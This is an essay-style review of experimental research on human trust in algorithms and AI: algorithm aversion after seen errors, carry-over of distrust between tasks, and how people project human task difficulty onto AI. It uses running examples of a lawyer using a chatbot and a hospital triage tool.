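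So custom seems to account for much of people's reluctance to keep using an algorithm that errs, but not for all of their disapproval. However, in the story, the system also depended on the usual method, which is a practical reason to keep it. Participants also only read about errors, with no money at stake and no experience of using either method. Still, if the result carries over to hospitals, a triage tool will be at a disadvantage in its first years, because nurses have always ranked the patients and a missed heart attack will look like the result of an experiment.

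#### Overconfidence

Some apparent distrust of machines may be excessive trust in oneself. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* argues that people who overestimate their own abilities will keep choosing themselves over an algorithm they are unlikely to beat. Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence for this in a study in which every participant saw both a person and the model make forecasts. Fewer participants chose the model when the researchers paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. The easier target raised participants' confidence in their own forecasts from 2.67 to 3.20 out of 5 but did not significantly change their confidence in the model.

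People also bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. But overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because seeing the model perform reduced the share of people who bet on it by about 23 percentage points even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

A wish to keep some control may also matter. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* repeated a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues and confirmed that people use an algorithm significantly more when they can adjust its results, even by a few per cent. Giving them a say in the algorithm's design increased use much less.

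### When seeing the results raises trust

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, found that telling people how an imperfect AI had done increased their trust in it. Seeing an AI's errors therefore does not always drive people away.

In two experiments, a total of 1,511 people read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including how the two had rated each other's looks, sincerity and humour, and estimated the chance that the couple would want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The AI had been right about 79% of the time on data outside its training set. Half of the conditions showed the true outcome after each couple, and some also explained which facts had influenced the AI's prediction.

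Feedback raised the weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, even though it showed them the AI's mistakes as well as its successes. Explanations had no reliable effect. A difference in accuracy may explain why the feedback result contrasts with the 2015 studies. The dating AI was right four times in five, whereas the model for business students came within five percentiles of the correct answer only about 18% of the time, so people who watched it mostly saw it miss.

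#### The cost of advice that backfires

Ahn and colleagues also looked at cases where a participant's first estimate was closer to the truth than the AI's, and following the AI's advice made it worse. Among participants who received feedback, those who had followed harmful advice gave the AI less weight on the next couple, and their next estimate had a larger error. Participants without feedback could not know that the advice had hurt them. They showed no such loss of trust, and the association between following harmful advice and later error was less than a third as large.

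Accuracy fell because the AI was better than the participants on average, so one bad piece of advice was a poor reason to ignore the next. Some people went further and moved their estimates away from the AI's prediction, in 6.6% of cases with feedback and 3.2% without. Feedback also made people overshoot the prediction more often, for example by raising an estimate to 90% when the AI had predicted 70%. This rose from 8.5% to 21.3% of cases. Both responses increased error when they were large enough, which may be why feedback clearly raised trust but improved accuracy only slightly, and significantly in just one of the two experiments.

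The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance or randomly assign people to follow bad advice. People who follow a bad prediction closely may differ in other ways from people who ignore it. Those differences are less likely to explain the loss of trust, though, because the comparison group that got no feedback also included people who followed bad predictions closely.

#### Failures to replicate

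Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, looked for a sharp drop in trust after a single severe error and did not find one. Their participants managed flood defences and forecast the height of a river in ten rounds, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers made the advice badly wrong in the first round and good in the rest. Following the bad advice cost participants 30% of their money.

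The researchers had expected the use of advice to fall more after the algorithm's mistake than after the expert's, but the results did not confirm this. Over the following rounds, people's use of the algorithm grew more than their use of the expert. With only 87 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But it does show that trust can recover after a bad start if a person keeps using the system and sees it do well. That cannot happen when people must make one choice for all ten rounds, as in the first study of 2015, or when a board cancels a contract after one bad month.

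#### Preferences before any error

Many people prefer algorithms until they see them fail. In the 2015 studies, participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. Other researchers also found this preference, known as algorithm appreciation, and for a time the findings seemed to conflict on whether appreciation or aversion was normal.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, suggests that whether people prefer AI to humans depends on the task. They preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they saw it as more capable than humans and thought the task did not call for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples of tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. People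 probably prefer humans for triage, since patients want staff to consider their particular case. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, also finds that acceptance depends on an AI's capability and role.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* compares preferences for AI and for humans, so it does not measure how far trust falls after an error. It is still relevant because people who start out preferring the AI have more trust to lose. If people already favour humans for a task, an experimenter who uses it may find only a small drop in trust, because few participants would have chosen the AI even without the error.

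### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Most of the experiments above measure only overall reliance on the AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counted overreliance and underreliance separately. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

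Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to look, gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or that it was still being tested.

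Kahn and colleagues report that in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the public accepted wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. They classed far more trials as rejections of correct AI advice, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, but whether the adviser was a machine made little difference. The researchers think military training and courses on AI may have made the cadets more discerning, but they could not test this. They had also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

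The 45% figure is hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their 1,592 trials for the public roughly equal the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580). The 45% therefore seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the person sensibly kept it. If so, it does not measure how often people reject correct advice that contradicts them, and comparing it with the 9% cannot show which failure is more common.

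The evidence that cadets were better at resisting wrong advice is stronger, because people can't switch to a wrong answer they have already given. The researchers estimate that, in trials with wrong advice, members of the public followed it 18% of the time and cadets 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

Participants also did not see the AI's errors before they were asked to rely on it. The experiment therefore shows that people can be somewhat cautious without seeing mistakes, but not whether seeing them makes people reject more correct advice.

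### Whether the fall in trust is too large

A researcher can tell whether a fall in trust is an overcorrection only by knowing how accurate both the system and the alternative are. The 2015 studies measured both and found overcorrection in some beliefs but not in others.

In the first study, people who had seen neither forecaster thought that 47% of the model's forecasts would come within five percentiles of the truth. Those who had watched only the model thought 28% would. The true figure was about 18%, so their estimate was more realistic but still too high. They had learned nothing about their own accuracy, however, and thought that 33% of their own forecasts would come that close, when only about 14% did. Because they had lowered only their estimate of the model, they wrongly believed that they were better than it. A hospital board that receives reports of the triage tool's mistakes but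 not of the nurses' could make the same error.

This cannot explain the choices of people who had seen both forecasters. On average they still rated the model higher, at 37% against 32% for themselves, yet most of them bet on themselves. About a third had some reason to, having seen themselves do at least as well as the model on average. The model's advantage was also easy to miss, since over 15 practice forecasts it would typically have had 2.7 close hits to their 2.1. Betting on themselves also cost them fairly little, since their own forecasts would have earned them $1.38 and the model's $1.78.

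The larger airline study is better evidence of overcorrection. The model's error was about half the participants', and roughly 90% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. They still chose it less often than people who had not seen it. They also overestimated its average error by more, guessing 6.5 ranks, while people who had seen neither forecaster guessed 5.1 and the actual figure was about 4.4.

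In the call-centre experiment, the fall in reliance on the software was mostly an improvement. When a person and an adviser are equally accurate, the best policy on average is to give the adviser's estimate a weight of 50%. Berger and colleagues had found in a pretest that people's own estimates were off by 5.5%, the same as those of the adviser that did not improve. Compared with that 50% weight, people gave the software about 25 points too much when it was unfamiliar and about 10 points too little after eight rounds. They gave the equally accurate human expert 14 points too much, so their eventual reliance on the software was lower, but slightly closer to what its record justified.

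In the experiments by Tariq and colleagues, there is no way to work out which method participants should have chosen, because they knew how often one had failed but not how often the other would. Preferring the untested method could therefore be reasonable. Participants who forgave a human but not an algorithm for the same errors may have been biased, or may have had different beliefs about the alternative in each case. The dating experiment comes closer to showing an overreaction, since people who relied less on the AI after bad advice did worse on the next couple.

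Overseers outside the laboratory may have too little information to correct a mistaken reaction to an AI's error. The German science news service idw describes research by Professor de Véricourt, who suggests that people may override machines because they are not learning how to use them well, even without any deep distrust. If a nurse moves a patient down the list against a triage tool's advice and the patient goes home, she may never learn that the tool was right.

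These experiments also don't show whether seeing errors makes people better at telling right advice from wrong or only less willing to accept advice in general. Neither the weight people give to advice nor a single choice between forecasters can separate the two effects. Kahn and colleagues recorded reactions to right and wrong advice separately, but they didn't first show any participants the AI's errors.

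## Experiments on carry-over to other tasks of the same AI

If the lawyer starts using the chatbot to translate letters or explain prescriptions, she will remember that it invented a tax rule. Several research groups have studied such situations by making an AI do badly at one task and measuring how much people then trust or rely on it at another. They mostly find that distrust carries over, but only partly. They disagree about whether it carries over to tasks that look unrelated.

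### Confident mistakes in one of two subjects

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game. Each participant saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence in that answer. For each question, participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions were fictional and left out key information, so the stated confidence was the only clue. Normally it was a good clue, because the AI was right 70% of the time and stated a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong.

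In one version of the game, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrong, each time stating a confidence of at least 70%. The 30 people who played this version then bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a control group of 39 who saw no such mistakes. Other versions had one to nine confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions | Winnings from the 19th question on |
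|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

A single confident mistake by the AI lowered bets by about half a cent, which could easily be chance. Five mistakes lowered them by 1.4 cents, and further mistakes did not lower them any more. In the last 20 questions, people who had seen five mistakes could again tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as the control group could, but they were still less confident in acting on those judgments and bet 1.5 cents less.

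This caution cost them money. Participants gained as much for a correct judgement as they lost for a wrong one, so someone who is right nine times in ten gains 0.8 cents on average for every cent they bet, and should bet the maximum. The control group also bet too little, so the mistakes account only for the extra caution. Some of that caution was reasonable, because five confident mistakes in a row meant that something had gone wrong, and participants could not know whether it would happen again.

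To test carry-over, Dhuliawala and colleagues had another 62 people play with a mix of mathematics and trivia questions. The AI made its confident mistakes only in mathematics for half of them and only in trivia for the other half. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject where the AI made these mistakes and by 0.53 cents on the other, and both falls were statistically significant.

The fall on the unaffected subject was thus 56% of the fall on the affected one. If cents are a fair stand-in for estimated error rates, participants acted as if *r*, the link between the two subjects, were about 0.56. That is within the range of 0.4 to 0.9 that fits at least some of the evidence on real language models, although mathematics is less closely linked to other subjects than most subjects are. So this carry-over is not clearly excessive. Participants had also learned that the AI could be confidently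 wrong, and they had no particular reason to think this fault was limited to trivia.

The setting was artificial in ways that matter for the lawyer. Participants weren't experts in either subject, learned of every mistake from the experimenters, and finished the game in under seven minutes on average. They also saw each question labeled by subject, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the tax treatment of a medical expense has to decide for herself which field her question belongs to.

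### Witnessed errors and personal optimism

Biswas and colleagues studied carry-over between tasks that have less in common. They gave 240 American adults a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar mistakes, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Everyone did ten rounds of each task, and the researchers varied the order. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, learned the right answer, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

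People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task with an estimate about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis gives 4 points. The researchers call this irrational because they assume a rational person would reset their estimate completely when the task changes. That standard is too strict when both tasks involve the same AI, and a carry-over of 3 points in 10 is, if anything, low.

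Another problem with the benchmark is that people could reset completely and still produce the same result. Suppose one participant thinks AI is usually right and another thinks it is usually wrong. Even if both forget everything they have seen whenever the task changes, the first will tend to give higher estimates than the second, both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. Participants did differ in this way, with starting estimates 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. The main analysis makes some allowance for such differences but may not remove them entirely.

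Two further analyses in the appendices help separate the effect of witnessed errors from personal optimism. In one, Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with herself. If errors matter, she should start a task with a higher estimate after one that impressed her than after one that disappointed her. The link shrank to 0.4 points in 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken alone, this suggests that most of the apparent carry-over was optimism people already had.

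However, the comparison probably understates carry-over. If a participant happens to start her second task with an unusually high estimate, she will tend to end that task with a high estimate too. But her starting estimate for the next task will probably be lower than her starting estimate for the second, because that one was unusually high. With only two transitions per person, this pattern can hide a real effect.

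The other analysis uses the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task instead of what participants believed it was. This is a better test because the order of the tasks did not depend on how optimistic participants were. When the assistant had been 10 points more accurate on the previous task, participants started the next one with an estimate 0.9 points higher, a clearly significant effect. Someone who had just watched it get 30% of grammar questions right would therefore start about 5 points lower than someone who had just watched it get 90% of picture questions right.

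So witnessed errors did carry over, but by much less than the headline result suggests. The figure of 0.9 may be too low for a person's first change of task, because by the third task everyone had seen the assistant do both of the other tasks, in one order or the other. A participant who gave equal weight to everything she had seen would show no effect on the third task. The errors also may not have caused the effect, since the assistant was always bad at grammar and always good at pictures. Something else about the grammar task might have made participants start lower after it.

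When the researchers analyzed accuracy and beliefs together, accuracy no longer had an effect of its own. They take this to mean that the true record shapes expectations only through subjective impressions. One would expect this if errors matter, because an error can hardly affect what a person expects next without first affecting what she thinks of the assistant.

Participants also changed their estimates slowly within each task. The estimates moved in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, given the prior experience implied by participants' replies to hypothetical questions. This seems to conflict with the idea that people overreact to machine errors. The true fraction may be somewhat higher than half, because many of those replies failed the researchers' quality checks, and random noise in the rest would make people appear to update less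 than they do. However, looser checks gave nearly the same result.

In this experiment, the errors would have had little effect on reliance in the next task. Participants were more likely to let the assistant answer when they thought it was more accurate, but a 5-point drop in their estimate of its accuracy would lower a 50% chance of delegating to only about 48%.

### When people know the AI's record on the other task

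The lawyer hasn't seen how well the chatbot explains prescriptions, so some carry-over from tax is reasonable. Carry-over is harder to justify when people have seen plenty of the AI's work on the task itself. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested this second case with 611 people in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants played farmers who had to forecast how much water two fictional crops would need, given the hours of sunshine, temperature and wind speed.

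For one crop, the researchers told participants that temperature did not matter and wind mattered a lot, which made forecasting fairly easy. For the other, participants had to work out the pattern themselves. They saw the AI's forecasts and errors for both crops in 20 example rounds and 10 practice rounds. In another 10 rounds that counted towards their pay, they made a forecast for each crop and then chose whether to replace it with the AI's.

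In some groups, the AI forecast both crops as well as possible. In others, it was just as good at the easy crop but made systematic errors on the hard one. Those errors reduced the share of easy-crop forecasts that people delegated to the AI from 46% to 35%. In a second version of the experiment, where the weather caused rare, large surprises instead of frequent small ones, the share fell from 52% to 41%.

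This is stronger evidence of overcorrection than the betting game or the three-task experiment. Participants had seen the AI forecast the easy crop 30 times, so its record on the hard crop should have made little difference. Its average error on the easy crop was about a third of theirs, so keeping their own forecasts usually cost them money. They could not have been trying to save effort either, because they had to make both forecasts before deciding what to delegate.

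In the version with rare surprises, the AI's errors on the hard crop did not significantly change participants' confidence in its easy-crop forecasts or their estimates of how accurate those forecasts were. But participants rated the AI as less reliable and less trustworthy overall, and they delegated the easy crop to it less. Their overall opinion of the AI seems to have influenced their decision to delegate the easy crop, even though they had much better information for making that decision.

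Carry-over was different in the other direction. When the AI made errors on the easy crop but not on the hard one, participants in some conditions delegated the hard crop more. The practice rounds had let them see that the AI was good at the crop they were bad at, which may explain this choice.

Without such a record, people seem to treat errors they can recognise as a warning about output they cannot judge. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people reviewed an AI that named either shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as a rectangle or a horse. Others were shapes the researchers had invented, or animals few people know, such as the markhor and the perentie. Participants said whether they agreed with each answer and never learned whether it was right.

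The AI did well at first, then badly, then well again. When it began to misidentify familiar things, people also agreed with it less on unfamiliar ones. Their position was close to the lawyer's, since they caught the errors with their own knowledge and then had to judge answers they could not check. But naming familiar animals and naming unfamiliar ones are very similar tasks, much more so than explaining a prescription and answering a tax question.

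Before the final phase, Pareek and colleagues showed some participants a message about the earlier errors. A message saying that the AI's underlying model had been updated raised trust above its initial level, while one denying responsibility left trust lower than no message did. Trust differed even though the AI was equally accurate in every group. People may hold past errors against an AI only while they think it is the same AI.

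Carry-over also appears in more natural work, where people judge quality for themselves. In *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), bilingual writers used the same AI writing assistant to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. Language models tend to be weaker in Spanish than in English. Writers who started in Spanish later used the assistant less for the English advertisement than writers who started in English did.

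There was moderate evidence that writers who began in English used the Spanish assistant more. Tiredness, or having learned to manage without the assistant, might lead writers to use it less on their second advertisement, but would not explain why they used it more. The change in use did no measurable harm. When other people read the advertisements and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity, they gave about the same amount whichever language the writers had used first.

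### Carry-over and similarity

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) systematically varied how similar the tasks were, which none of the experiments above did. They recruited 32 people on a university campus. In one part of the study, participants watched a real robot either pick up household objects or find its way around a room. In the other, they sat in a simulated self-driving car as it parked or drove through traffic.

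Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. Then they watched the machine succeed twice or fail twice at one kind of task. The failures were mild. For example, the machine missed an apple it was trying to grasp or stopped short of a parking space. Before and after watching, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks.

Trust carried over much more between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the robot for another task of the same type differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in it for the task they had watched. For a task of a different type, the average difference was 1.78 points. Trust also changed more between the two ratings when the task was of the same type. So someone who had watched the robot drop a bottle would lose more trust in its ability to pick up a can than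 in its ability to walk to the door.

Soh and colleagues also found that trust changed for tasks of a different type, by less but still significantly. The evidence for this smaller carry-over is weaker than it appears, because the researchers measured the size of each change but not its direction. A person whose rating of a task fell from 5 to 4 counted the same as one whose rating rose from 4 to 5, so people who gave slightly different answers the second time would also appear to change. This problem does not affect the comparison between types, since random variation would be present in both. The researchers also report that trust transferred between tasks in their later experiments, which measured behaviour such as taking over the controls.

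The perceived difficulty of the tasks also mattered. After participants watched the car succeed at one manoeuvre, their trust in it differed less between that manoeuvre and an easier one (a gap of 1.25 points) than between that manoeuvre and a harder one (2.43). This makes sense, since a car that can handle a busy roundabout can probably handle an empty one. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but this result was too uncertain to rely on.

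The researchers then built several mathematical models of how trust spreads. One is Bayesian and places each task at a point in an imaginary space, with similar tasks close together. The link between two tasks is e^(−d²), where *d* is the distance between them after some rescaling. The link is 1 at a distance of 0, 0.37 at a distance of 1, and 0.02 at a distance of 2. It corresponds to *r* in the lawyer's case, except that it depends on which two tasks she is comparing. Such models predicted people's ratings better than older ones that gave each person a single level of trust in the machine.

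Vafa and colleagues examined similarity over a much wider range of subjects. Their respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, medicine, moral philosophy and logic puzzles.

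When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's minds. They therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. As a result, the full set of judgements contains many more changes than a random selection would.

The prediction model also shows what people respond to. The researchers tested how often different versions ranked a pair of questions that changed beliefs above a pair that did not (guessing would score 0.5). A version given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised the score to 0.69, and a version given the questions themselves scored 0.81. This last version predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change what people expected on a question about metabolism, but that a right answer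 about a television sitcom would not change what they expected in arithmetic.

Seeing an AI give a wrong answer seems to change people's beliefs about its other tasks more often than seeing it give a right one. For 10,000 random pairs, the model predicted an average chance of a change in belief of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both predictions may be too high because the model learned from a sample that the researchers had deliberately filled with changes. The difference between them is more credible, since the same pattern appeared in the respondents' own judgements. It is also how people should respond under Bayes' rule if they expect most answers to be right. The figures don't measure how large the changes were.

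Seeing an AI succeed can also mislead people. Some respondents saw Llama 2, an older language model, answer an economics question correctly and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. When Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, GPT-4 best matched people's expectations if they were willing to use a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. If they required 99%, GPT-4 came last, because its good answers had made people too confident about its other answers. The differences at that level were small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and all eight models are now old. Still, the results suggest that a person who sees an AI do well in her own field may trust it too much in another.

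### Fields that seem unrelated

The survey by Vafa and colleagues seems to contradict the other experiments. It found that for most pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one did not change people's expectations for the other, whereas in the other experiments mistakes in trivia lowered bets on mathematics and poor grammar checking lowered expectations of a travel planner.

Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of evidence. Respondents in the survey saw one answer at a time from a model they knew nothing about. If the lawyer expected one error in ten based on ten answers, one more correct answer should lower her estimate for a task with a link of 0.5 by only half a percentage point, and one error should raise it by about four. Both changes are easy to ignore. Players of the betting game, by contrast, saw five confident mistakes, and users of the grammar checker saw seven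 errors in ten rounds.

The rest of the difference could be explained by two reactions to errors. People may form a general impression of the AI, which affects their trust in it for every task. They may also draw specific conclusions about what it is bad at and apply them to tasks that seem similar. In the betting game, the 0.53-cent fall on the unaffected subject would then come mostly from the general reaction, and the additional 0.41-cent fall on the affected subject would come from the specific one. This split is rough because mathematics and trivia questions looked much the same on the screen, so some of the 0.53 cents may be due to that similarity.

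The robot study fits the same account. People's general trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in it for tasks like the ones they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of a different type. A general impression therefore only partly predicts how a person will treat an unrelated task. In the farming experiment, the general impression was enough to change what people delegated even when their beliefs about the easy crop had hardly changed.

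This predicts that one invented tax rule will barely affect the lawyer's trust in the chatbot as a translator. If it invents several and states each one confidently, she will probably trust it a little less for everything, and noticeably less for questions about contracts or employment law. The general loss of trust should matter most for tasks where she knows least about the chatbot's performance. It may also fade. The experiments on repeated errors measured trust within minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that people may react less strongly when more time passes between uses.

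A lawyer's sense of which fields are similar may not match how a chatbot fails. Contracts seem close to tax because lawyers handle both, and medicine seems remote, but models invent references in fields as different as biomedicine and structural engineering. If she concludes that the chatbot is bad at law, she may refuse its help rewording a contract, which it can do well, and then accept an invented medical study because medicine is a different subject.

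## Experiments on mistakes that no competent person would make

A competent tax lawyer may misread a complicated rule, but she does not make one up and cite it. She would stop trusting the work of a junior colleague who did, and she may judge a chatbot the same way. She knows tax law so well that many tasks in it seem easy to her, so many of the chatbot's errors there will look inexcusable. Whether those errors should also lower her trust in AI in other fields depends on whether tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI.

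### Why failing an easy task looks so bad

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, begin with how people judge each other. In their *ability model*, a person's chance of success at a task rises with their ability and falls with the task's difficulty. Able people rarely fail easy tasks, so someone who fails one is probably not very able. Failing a hard task is weaker evidence of low ability, because many able people fail hard tasks too.

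Suppose the lawyer thinks a new colleague has a 30% chance of being weak, and then sees him get one question wrong. The first two rows of the table apply Bayes' rule to this case, with invented failure rates. The last row does the same for the chatbot, using the error rates assumed earlier for shaky and sound systems and assuming that both questions are equally hard for AI.

| Who failed | Failure rate if weak or shaky | Failure rate if strong or sound | Chance of being weak or shaky |
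|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, easy question | 10% | 1% | 81% |
| Colleague, hard question | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| Chatbot, either question | 20% | 5% | 63% |

If she judges the chatbot as she would a colleague, she will overreact when it fails the easy question (81% instead of 63%) and underreact when it fails the hard one (46% instead of 63%).

Failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability only if weak performers fail it far more often than strong ones. In the table, weak performers fail the easy question ten times as often as strong ones, and the hard question twice as often. (Dreyfuss and Raux print the inequality for failures in reverse, apparently by mistake, since their prediction requires the version given here.) Mistyping a date doesn't meet this condition, because good lawyers do it nearly as often as bad ones.

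Dreyfuss and Raux call it *human projection* when people assume that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI. In their formula, a person's estimate of a task's difficulty for the AI is λ × (its difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (its real difficulty for the AI). λ ranges from 0, where the person ignores human difficulty, to 1, where they rely on it alone. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that people start from human difficulty and correct it with what they know about AI. The less reliable that knowledge is, the larger λ becomes.

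### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. These adults solved 67% of the problems on average, while ChatGPT 3.5 from August 2023, which is far behind today's models, solved 82%. It got about a fifth of the problems wrong whether people found them easy or hard.

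In the experiment, 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on ten of the problems, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT had done. Participants first solved each problem themselves, which gave them a sense of how hard it was. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, close to its actual score. But people expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and only 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

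For each ten-point rise in difficulty, participants lowered their estimates by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for a person. They may have projected only about half of human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have projected all of it but thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. The second explanation is plausible because the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people lowered their estimates for a person by only 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

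Participants then estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had solved one very hard problem, saw how the same person or ChatGPT had done on a different problem, and could revise their estimate. The results imply that a failure by ChatGPT on an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, compared with a difference of about 11 points for a human. Difficulty affected estimates more when ChatGPT succeeded, with a solution to a hard problem raising them by about 13 points more than a solution to an easy one.

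### Trusting AI with easy tasks because it can do hard ones

Human projection can also lead to overreliance. Someone who projects fully and sees AI beat people at hard problems will conclude that it is more able than people, and so must beat them at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that in their model such a person settles on using AI either for both kinds of problem or for neither. If she uses it for neither, she never sees results that could change her mind.

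They tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or the AI and saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who would solve ten more problems from each set. Using people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones would give the best average score, 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using AI for everything would give 13.2, which is 1.2 fewer, and using people for everything would give 10.1, which is 4.3 fewer.

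For some participants, the AI was presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For others, it was described in neutral language as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% used AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group, so the neutral presentation seems to have helped people choose better as well as making them more wary.

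These groups had only 59 and 58 members, though. In an earlier sample of 309 people, wholesale adoption was also lower with the black box, but the share choosing the best policy was no higher. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those people had misjudged which set was harder for humans, so they told the second sample that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. The evidence that neutral presentation reduces wholesale adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions.

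The hospital board could make the same mistake if the triage tool's makers show it spotting a rare disease that doctors had missed. The board may conclude that the tool would never overlook an ordinary heart attack, because a doctor who could diagnose the rare disease would never overlook one.

### Wrong answers that make no sense

An error can also look stupid because it is far from a sensible answer. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong question. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to put one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

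The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges in which two users asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. Parents rated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand each question in the way Dewey had. Another 905 people, who were parents or hoped to be, then read three useful exchanges followed by two failures. About half of them saw the more reasonable failures from the pairs, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

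The less reasonable failures lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more reasonable ones did. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. The difference in choices is clear, but the evidence on actual use is weak because those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

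Dewey was equally accurate for both groups, and users rated most of its answers as very useful, but the participants didn't know that. They might reasonably have thought that a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food has a worse method of matching questions than one that confuses two questions about car seats. Showing that they were wrong would require comparing many chatbots and finding that those that make absurd errors are no less accurate overall. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, because a user who knows little about an AI may have no better starting point than how people perform.

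### Noticing an error and drawing conclusions from it

Another reason people lose trust when automation fails at something they can easily do themselves may be that they notice the error. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of the brain's responses to errors by automated agents, gives this explanation.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that people think labels are less accurate when the errors are on easy cases. Participants saw 30 sentences by people who wanted to buy a laptop or a jacket, each with a label saying which product it described. A sentence asking for lots of pockets and a hood was easy to label, while one asking for something cheap and new was impossible. In three of the groups, 8 of the 30 labels were wrong, making them 73% accurate. Participants estimated the accuracy at 66% when the errors were on easy sentences,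 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on impossible ones.

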